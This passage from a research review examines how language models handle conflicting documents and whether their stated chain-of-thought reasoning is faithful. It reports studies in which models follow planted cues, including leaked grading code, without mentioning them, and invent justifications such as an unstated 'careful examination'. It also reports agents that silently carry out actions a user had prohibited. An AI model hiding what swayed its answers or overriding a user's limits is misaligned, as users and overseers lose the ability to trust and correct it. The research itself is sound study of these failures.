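Another possible explanation for the high scores is that the probe detected the number of documents. Yang and colleagues created the consistent versions by removing the documents that caused the conflict. Temporal samples contain only 2.3 documents on average, so this often left a single document. The news articles are some evidence against this explanation, because the researchers removed documents there too and the probe still failed.

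Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, avoided this problem by always supplying five documents. They made three versions of 2,391 questions. In one version, a single document contained the answer. In another, two documents contained contradictory answers, and in the last, none contained an answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant. They also replaced real names with others so that models couldn't answer from memory.

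Their probes predicted the version from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Across 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, the probes were right 69% to 91% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a classifier based only on the words in the documents was right 36% of the time.

The probes often detected conflicts that the models didn't report. For OLMo-3.1-32B, the probe detected 90% of the conflicts, while the model reported 44% of them, averaged over four prompts. The figures were 84% and 58% for gpt-oss-20b, and 94% and 76% for Qwen3-4B.

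Huq and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that better prompts alone can't close this gap. The best prompt for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model they tested, matched the probe's overall accuracy of 82%. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled examples.

Although every input contained five documents, the probes may have detected repeated text rather than the contradiction. The second contradictory document was a copy of the first with a different answer, so only the conflicting inputs contained two nearly identical documents.

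A probe may detect a signal that the model does not use. For example, a probe might be able to estimate a document's length from the activations even if the length has no effect on the answer. To find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

### The influence of the first document

A model can leave a conflict out of its answer because one document dominates the answer. To measure this dominance, Yang and colleagues adapted Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

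They start with a finished answer and give a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, different subsets of the documents. For each subset *S*, it computes *v*(*S*), the average log-probability per token of the answer. A higher value means that these documents make the answer more likely. A document's contribution is the average amount by which adding it raises *v*, over all the orders in which the documents could be added. With two documents, the contribution of Document A is:

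½ × [(*v*(A) − *v*(none)) + (*v*(A and B) − *v*(B))]

Suppose the answer is "It opened in 1931" and, using invented numbers, *v* is −3.0 without documents, −1.0 with Document A, −2.6 with Document B and −1.2 with both. Document A contributes ½ × (2.0 + 1.4) = 1.7 and Document B contributes ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1, so their shares are about 94% and 6%.

The balance score measures how unequal the shares are. If *n* documents have shares *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, sorted from smallest to largest, the score is the sum of (2*i* − *n* − 1) × *p*ᵢ over all documents, divided by *n* − 1. Negative contributions count as zero. The score is 0 when all documents contribute equally and 1 when one document contributes everything. With two documents, it is the difference between their shares, so the library answer scores about 0.89.

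On ambiguity samples, the scores ranged from 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.42 for Llama-3.1-8B. The measure agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, though this agreement was only moderate (kappa of 0.50 to 0.52).

An answer can be balanced without acknowledging a conflict. For example, "It opened in 1931 and 1934" could score well because it draws on both documents. The measure is better suited to showing which documents the model relied on.

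The first document often had the most influence on Llama-3.1-8B. It accounted for 69% of the measured influence on ambiguity samples, 38.4% on granularity samples and 35.0% on perspective samples. Given the average number of documents, equal shares would be roughly 34%, 19% and 22%, respectively. All seven models favoured the early documents to some extent.

Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents, which tests whether models favoured the first document because it was the most useful one in these datasets. The first document's share fell to 59.0% on ambiguity samples, so its content may explain part of the effect, but most of the effect remained. On perspective samples, the share rose to 47.4%. The paper presents this test as a failed attempt to fix the bias by reordering, but shuffling can't be expected to stop a model from favouring whichever document comes first.

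This seems to contradict *WikiContradict*, where swapping the two passages made little difference, but the studies measured different things. On the grading scale of Hou and colleagues, "1931" and "1934" are both partially correct, so a model that always used the first passage would get the same score after a swap. Position could therefore affect which answer a model gives without affecting how often it acknowledges the conflict. Their prompt also allowed contradictory information and contained only two passages.

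Not all models prefer early documents, either. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, tested the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B on pairs of contradictory documents from *FaithEval*. It followed the second document in 50% of cases in the original order and in 52% of the clear cases after they swapped the documents. The even split in the original order may reflect how they chose the questions, but the result after the swap suggests no strong preference for the first document.

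### Changing the activations

Researchers can add a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it writes, a method called steering. If the answer changes as predicted, the model probably uses the signal those numbers represent.

Yang and colleagues used steering to reduce the influence of the first document. They recorded the activations for each document on its own, took the average, and shifted the activations for the combined prompt towards it. On ambiguity samples, the balance score of Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.42 to 0.31, and that of GPT-OSS-20B from 0.40 to 0.29. Llama's accuracy on temporal questions roughly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.7%, while GPT-OSS-20B gained less than one point. These results suggest that the imbalance in the activations affects the answers. The researchers didn't measure whether the models acknowledged more conflicts.

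Assefa and Cho did measure acknowledgement. Without an instruction to mention conflicts between the documents, Qwen did so in 10.9% of its answers. With such an instruction, it mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 answers, including 22.4% in which it declined to choose a side. In 47%, it ignored the instruction and gave a plain, one-sided answer. (Most of the rest were cut off or unclear.)

They looked for two separate signals in the activations. They found the signal for the choice of document by subtracting the average activations for answers that followed Document 1 from the average for answers that followed Document 2. This signal separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

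The model also seemed to use this signal. In 200 test cases, the rate at which it followed Document 2 rose from 51.5% to 74.7% when Assefa and Cho strengthened the signal, and fell to 32.2% when they reversed it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

In another check, the neurons that contribute to this signal responded more strongly to contradictory documents than to two copies of one document or to a document and its paraphrase. Their response therefore seems to depend on the contradiction and not just on repeated or similar text.

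The signal for mentioning the conflict was weaker, with an AUC of 0.77. It also appeared in a later layer and was clearest just before the model began its answer, whereas the signal for the choice of document was clearest as the model wrote the answer. This suggests that choosing a document and reporting the conflict are at least partly separate processes. A model could therefore choose "1931" without that choice causing it to mention 1934.

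Assefa and Cho next selected 109 cases in which Qwen had ignored the instruction and couldn't answer the question from memory. Strengthening the reporting signal made the model mention the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second change that discouraged it from choosing a side raised this to 46, or 42%. In one case, one document dated the first *Pokémon* game to 1996 and another to 1989. Qwen originally answered 1989. After steering, it attributed each year to its document and explained that it couldn't resolve the conflict from the documents alone.

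The documents and the instruction stayed the same, so in these 46 cases the model had what it needed to report the conflict. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can notice a conflict and still not report it. But 56 of the answers remained one-sided even with both changes, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model missed those conflicts or the steering was too weak.

The published results for this kind of steering also cover only contradictory documents. If the steering made Qwen report conflicts even between documents that agree, it would have made the model more likely to give warnings in general, rather than better at reporting conflicts it had detected. Rerunning the 109 questions with documents that agree would test this.

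The result may not hold for other models. With the same kind of instruction, Gemma 3 1B mentioned the conflict in only about 10% of its answers, judging by the published counts. Assefa and Cho could read a similar reporting signal from its activations, but they don't claim that steering made it report more conflicts. Both models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which may handle conflicts differently. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which operators who use a model through a company's interface usually don't have.

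### When the output has no room for a report

Sometimes the required output leaves no place to mention a conflict. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax experiment, a model that noticed the contradiction could leave the answer empty but couldn't explain why. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instructs models to "Answer with only the full name", so a model that follows the instruction closely can't add that the sources disagree. When inputs of about 1,000 words supported two different names, nearly every response gave only one.

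Agents can have the same problem. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, the agent study described earlier, Pandey tested three open models on 52 conflicts between a stored user preference and a written procedure. In one task, the user asks the agent to deploy an application, but the stored preference is to use an old server address and the procedure requires a new one. Like the persona experiment, the study mainly tests conflicts between instructions, although some tasks also involve conflicting facts.

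Across 1,383 runs, the agents mentioned the conflict or explained their choice in 5.1% and stopped to ask the user in 5.9%. In the remaining 89.0%, they disclosed nothing. Pandey identified disclosures by searching for certain phrases, so the true share of runs with no disclosure may be somewhat lower.

Much of this silence comes from the form of the output. An agent acts by writing a tool call, a structured command such as deploy("api.v2.com") that other software carries out. This call has a place for the server address but none for a comment. In nearly all the runs in which an agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, the call was its entire output, so the user learned nothing about the other address.

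Pandey describes disclosure as "structurally unavailable" in these runs, which is a little too strong, because the agents could write text alongside a call and did so in 11 runs. The format also can't explain every omission, because 354 of the 506 outputs that contained text (70%) didn't mention the conflict.

Position also affected the agents' choices, but in the opposite direction to its effect on Yang and colleagues' summaries. When the conflict was about facts or procedures, all three models followed the written procedure 6 to 28 points more often when it was closer to the task at the end of the prompt. When the conflict was about the format of the answer, two of the models followed it less often when it was closer. An operator therefore can't rely on one order to make models treat both sources equally.

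Resolving a conflict without mentioning it can have serious consequences when an agent's actions are hard to undo. In some tasks, the user's stored preference prohibited an action that the procedure required, such as migrating a database or emailing clients. GPT-OSS-20B took the action in 28% of these runs, and in 90% after Pandey added a general instruction that the procedure takes precedence. A user who relied on the prohibition would usually have received no warning.

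Pandey suggests checking the preferences and procedures for conflicts before they reach the agent, so that the system can ask the user first. A simpler option would be a required field in the tool call where the agent lists any conflicting instructions or sources. The study tested neither approach, and the field would help only with conflicts that the agent had noticed.

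## Whether stated reasoning mentions what swayed the answer

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may mislead a user about why the model chose 1931 over 1934. The reasoning might read, "Document A is more detailed, so the library opened in 1931." But models often favour whichever document comes first, and if the order decided the answer, this plausible explanation is false.

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the reasoning looks to a reader, and from correctness, which concerns the answer. The sentence about Document A is plausible, and 1931 may be the right year, but the reasoning is unfaithful if the model chose Document A because of its position. Reasoning that said "I chose Document A because it came first" would be faithful, even though that is a poor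 reason to choose it.

Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly because nobody can read a model's whole computation. Most test one part of faithfulness instead. They give the model a hint that favours a particular answer and check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint when the answer changes.

### The planted-cue test step by step

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) illustrates the test with a multiple-choice question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash.

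1. The researchers ask the question without a cue. The model answers "Mississippian", which is correct.
2. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
3. They keep the case only if the model switches to "Hohokam".
4. A judge model reads the reasoning behind the new answer and records whether it mentions the professor.

In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it claimed that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and did not mention the professor. A reader of the second response could not tell that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

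Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions with four options each, then ask them again with a cue favouring an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the cued option on 200 questions, and its reasoning mentions the cue on 120 of those. The mention rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%.

Some of those 200 answers would have changed without the cue, because models don't always answer a question the same way twice. The answers that moved to an option the cue did not favour show roughly how many. If 60 answers moved to the two other options, or about 30 per option, then about 30 of the moves to the cued option were probably chance as well. If the reasoning in those 30 cases doesn't mention the cue, the corrected rate is 120 ÷ (200 − 30), or 71%.

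The correction matters most for weak cues. Chua and Evans found that 1% to 5% of answers changed without influence from a cue, while their cues typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers.

A cue that favours a wrong answer is also conflicting evidence. The professor supports one answer, and what the model learned in training supports another. If the input also contains a document about the Mississippian culture, both sides are in the prompt, and the conflict is the same kind as the one about the library. A model that adopts the professor's answer without mentioning the professor has failed to acknowledge the conflict.

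### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model demonstrations in which the correct option was always (A). The pattern made the model more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but in its reasoning it justified that choice on other grounds, without mentioning the pattern. Chua and Evans, who built on this work, report the same result for other cues and older models such as GPT-3.5.

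The experiment also suggests a risk in demonstrations of conflicting documents. If the first document happens to be right in every demonstration, the model may learn to trust whichever document comes first, and its reasoning may never mention this.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used questions from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They planted six kinds of cue:

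- the user's own opinion
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square next to the correct option in every demonstration and next to the cued option in the real question
- question metadata that includes an answer
- leaked code from the program that grades the answer
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young later repeated the experiment with other models.

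Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones. Their strict standard required the reasoning to describe the cue's effect on the answer, not just repeat the cue. The table shows how often the models met it.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marking the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
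| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer placed in the model's earlier turn | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The reasoning models mentioned what swayed them much more often than the ordinary ones did, but only for some cues. When the user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", all the models almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason for changing their answers. Chua and Evans suspect that models treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others, and an expert's opinion is a respectable reason to change one's mind.

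A model that mentions every cue it sees would do well on this test even if the cues had no effect on it. Chua and Evans therefore checked how often the judge credited models with mentioning an influence when the answer had not switched. The reasoning models kept their advantage on most cues after this correction, but they did no better on the last cue in the table and on "Are you sure?" than if they had mentioned influences at random.

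They also tried an instruction to "include all relevant factors in your reasoning", which did not significantly raise the ordinary models' rates. The instruction is vague, so a more specific one might still work, but the result resembles the small gains from general instructions to consider all perspectives.

Training may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of model. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, a program that scores whole responses, while DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one response admitted the cue's influence. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that didn't in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect because the researchers used GPT-4o in place of reward models they couldn't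 access.

### Rates for newer models

In 2026, Young tested the six kinds of cue on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The cues moved 10,276 answers to the cued option. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. Among the types of cue, the rate was lowest for an answer attributed to the model itself (35.5%), second lowest for a professor's opinion (53.9%) and highest for a message about unauthorised access (79.4%).

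These rates look much higher than those of Chen and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's and 39% in theirs. But the two experiments are hard to compare because Young's cues were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access told the model to use the information.

The scoring method also affects the results. Young's second method searched the reasoning for expected phrases, such as a reference to the professor, then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two methods on the same responses.

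| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single percentage can express, because the result changes with the method of measurement. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. For the professor cue, the overall rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often judged that their reasoning didn't depend on the professor's opinion.

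The looser standard may be more useful for acknowledging conflicts. A user who reads "the professor says B, but the evidence points to A" knows about the disagreement even if the reasoning misstates which side decided the answer. But the user has to see the reasoning, and the final answers mentioned the cues far less often.

#### Claude, GPT and Gemini

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on testing the model, that it had no viable evaluation of this kind because recent models no longer regularly misbehaved in the way the test requires.

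*Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports otherwise ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). An automated research system ran Chen and colleagues' test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models. Every Claude model still followed cues, though the newer ones did so less often than those from the original study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to a user's opinion favouring a wrong option, but the black square moved its answer to a wrong one on 24% of questions.

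All 30 models mentioned cues more reliably when the cue was wrong than when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the method. A correct cue can change the answer only on questions that the model first got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 got about 31% of such questions right when asked again without any cue, so in those cases there may have been no influence to report. After the researchers dropped questions that a model ever got right without a cue, the median difference was still 19 points. This is fairly good news for conflicting evidence, since users most need to hear about misleading sources.

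The newest GPT models, GPT-5.6, followed wrong cues comparatively often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned its cues fairly often. But OpenAI and Google show only a summary of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newer models, and the summary may have left out a mention that the full text contained. The drop in mentions could therefore come from a change in what OpenAI displays rather than in what the models write.

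The post also supports Young's point about scoring. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 was close to the 39% reported by Chen and colleagues, but it was much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same responses. One disputed response contains a long argument that a patient has the right to refuse insulin, followed by a remark that the grading code expected a different option, which the model then chose. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as acknowledging the cue, and Claude 3 Opus did not.

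#### Cues inside documents and tool results

In most of these tests, the cue is part of the user's message, but in practice much of the evidence arrives in retrieved documents or tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes a difference.

Their cues revealed the user's preferences, such as political views, before a contested question, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the user.

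All 15 open models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between tool results and user messages ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The study did not test factual evidence, but if the same pattern holds there, models will be least likely to mention the influence of retrieved documents.

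Gema and colleagues also tested two system prompts. Telling models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because it became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points for any model.

One weakness of the study is that an answer can match the user's view by chance. Each topic had two sides, and across all the models only 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on the condition, so some answers counted as silently following the cue may have had nothing to do with it. A model that relies less on tool results would then also seem less open about using them.

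*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) looks at inputs with opposing sources, though it uses "faithfulness" to mean sticking to the assigned task. When GPT-4o departed from the task, its reasoning most often discussed the documents' structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet typically wrote a safety assessment instead of doing the task. Its reasoning looks responsible, and a reader would need to see the original instruction to notice that anything is missing.

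### Contradictory answers to paired questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue, since planted cues are artificial. They asked models to compare two things, then repeated the question in a separate conversation with the two things swapped. If the answer to "Is X south of Y?" is no, the answer to "Is Y south of X?" must be yes, barring ties.

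When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often incorrectly answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second.

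Each argument looks reasonable by itself, and a user would normally see only one. Together they suggest that a general tendency to answer "no" influenced the model's answer, and that the model then produced an argument to fit that answer.

The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions about places, books, films and similar subjects, with 10 responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

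- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points above or below one half.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this tendency.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
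| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did best here too. Their rates are so low that ambiguous questions could account for some of the remaining cases. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous. An earlier version of the test with weaker filtering gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

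Reversing a question might make the model recall different facts, such as another release date for the same film, and base its answer on them, so the test doesn't prove that the model decided first and reasoned afterwards. Differing facts alone could explain about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model. But in about 18% of them, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument, as with the river and the salt flat.

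Low rates on the paired-question test don't contradict high omission rates on planted-cue tests, because the planted-cue rate covers only answers that the cue changed, while the paired-question rate covers all pairs, including the great majority on which the model had no reason to go wrong. The paired-question test also detects only large, consistent tendencies, so its rates are better read as a minimum.

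Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem in solutions to difficult mathematics questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every exponent *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed to have made a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in its reasoning. Its final answer was correct. A model could likewise write "after comparing all the documents" without having compared them.

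### What a missing mention means

The most common objection to planted-cue tests is that omitting something is not the same as misrepresenting it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any explanation in words compresses the computation behind it, so reasoning that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The same responses often look more faithful in tests that alter or remove the reasoning.

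To support this, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion and the model was the small Gemma 3 4B, the chance rose to almost 90% with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the professor's opinion shapes the reasoning every time, but only some responses mention it.

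The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one response. If each response has only a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and a single false mention among the 16 responses is enough to count. But judge errors can't fully explain the result, because the rate hardly rose for the metadata and black-square cues. Those flat results also weaken the argument, because they suggest that models rarely mention some cues even when asked many times.

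Evidence is mixed on whether brevity leads models to omit a cue's influence. Chua and Evans compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, where only one response acknowledged the cue's influence. The one that omitted it was shorter in 69% to 82% of pairs. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that didn't mention the cue was longer on average. Harder questions may produce longer reasoning, so comparing responses to the same question is probably fairer.

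A cue can also change an answer without having much influence. If a model is almost evenly split between two options, a weak cue is enough to change its answer, and an account of its main reasons could fairly omit the cue. The planted-cue test does not distinguish this from a case where the cue outweighed strong evidence. Asking each question many times without the cue would show how close the decision was.

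*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers another explanation, which is that a model's reasoning steps generally help it reach an answer, and it leaves out the professor because mentioning the professor may not help. On this view, the cue often nudges the reasoning along the way, and the model isn't just inventing a justification for an answer it has already chosen. The blogger nostalgebraist had made a broader objection in *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* (2024). As Arcuschin and colleagues summarise it, other ways of explaining a model's behaviour have similar problems with faithfulness and reveal less.

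These objections weaken the claim that the stated reasoning is false. But whatever the reason for an omission, a user who relies on the stated reasoning to learn about conflicting evidence remains uninformed. Many researchers still treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treat it as a way to make models interpretable.

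#### When the model needs the reasoning

Stated reasoning may be more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. A model can copy "the answer is C" from metadata without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to decode a complicated cue. Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot and Hao (2026) write in *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable* that the models in those tests often followed simple cues without mentioning them, but worked through complex cues openly when they followed them.

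Dhoot and Hao repeated the test on 11 models from six families. Their simple cue stated the answer. A complex one might read "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the cue favours option C.

With the simple cue, models silently chose the cued option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than without a cue. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With the complex cue, no model's increase exceeded about 5 points. This low figure doesn't show that models would have been open about the complex cue, because they may just have ignored a cue that took effort to decode. Dhoot and Hao also found that models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it without any reasoning, so necessity is not the only reason they were open about it.

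METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. The problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Of 21,272 responses where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out. A separate model that saw the reasoning but not the clue recognised 99% of the responses that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

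METR had to write what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all. The result also depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which only requires a model to show its steps. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This counts as faithful because the calculation is visible. Under a stricter definition that required acknowledging the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

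Someone monitoring a model for misconduct may accept the relaxed definition, since the dream is suspicious enough. A user with conflicting sources needs the strict definition, because they need to know where the number came from. Most explicit conflicts also resemble the simple cues, because a model can read "1934" in Document B and discard it without writing anything down. An implicit conflict, such as the number of Lusitania survivors, is more likely to appear in the reasoning if the model does the subtraction.

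## Whether changing the stated reasoning changes the answer

Researchers plant a cue to check whether the stated reasoning mentions that particular influence. To find out whether the reasoning itself influenced the answer, they edit the reasoning and ask for the answer again.

Suppose a model receives the two documents about the library and writes: "Document A gives 1931. Document B gives 1934. Document B quotes the town's building register, so it is more reliable." It then answers "1934". The researchers keep the question and both documents in the prompt but replace the reasoning with an edited version.

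| Edit | Reasoning after the edit | If the answer changes | If the answer is still 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "Document A gives 1931. Document B gives 1934." | The missing sentence influenced the choice | The model probably settled on 1934 without that sentence |
| Insert an error | The last sentence now credits Document A with the register, and the model continues from there | The model relied on the text | The model ignored the text, or noticed the error and corrected it |
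| Paraphrase it | "A has 1931 and B has 1934. I trust B more because it cites the building register." | The exact wording mattered | The wording didn't matter, but the meaning may have |
| Replace it with filler | "... ... ..." | The model needed the words | The model could choose without them |

No single result is conclusive. If the written comparison is removed, the model can still compare the two documents without writing anything down, because both are still in the prompt. The answer may also change by chance, so each version needs several runs.

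### The first tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried all four edits on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 reasoning texts per question, averaging four sentences each.

They cut each piece of reasoning off after every sentence, asked for an answer, and plotted how often it matched the answer given after the full reasoning. They then measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if the answer never changed and larger the more the answer depended on the reasoning. They did the same for reasoning with an inserted mistake.

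| Questions | Area, cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
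| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers to the algebra problems, but fewer than 10% of those on the three science sets. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. If its answer had not depended on the reasoning, it would still have chosen 7.2%.

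Reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. Answers on LogiQA depended on the reasoning more than answers on any other dataset except the algebra problems, yet reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy. Similarly, a written comparison of two documents could change which one a model follows without improving the choice.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over no reasoning at all, so the extra computation from a longer text can't explain the gains. Rewording the beginning of the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests the wording didn't carry hidden information.

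Lanham and colleagues then compared how often reasoning changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

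The results also fit a less worrying explanation, that the larger model could already answer more of the questions, leaving less for the reasoning to change. As Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a model that knows the answer in advance can still accurately describe how it got there. The finding is also from 2023, when models reasoned only if prompted, so it may not hold for today's reasoning models. The link between a question's difficulty and the effect of the reasoning is more likely to have lasted. Choosing between two years is easy, so a model's written comparison of the library documents may affect its answer as little as its reasoning about school science did.

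### Explanations that fit the answer

An explanation can fully support an answer without having influenced it. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) prompted four models, including GPT-3, with examples that contained explanations, so that the models would write their own. The explanation came before the answer in one version and after it in the other, too late to affect it.

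In one set of questions, the model read short statements, such as that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and had to say who hangs out with a student. A program checked whether each explanation matched the statements and whether it implied the model's answer.

When InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote its explanation after its answer, 95% of the explanations implied that answer, although they could not have influenced it. When it wrote the explanation first, 65% did. The explanations written after the answer were also less accurate, with only 52% matching the statements, compared with 73% of those written first.

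An accurate explanation didn't guarantee a matching answer. In a test with Wikipedia passages, InstructGPT correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

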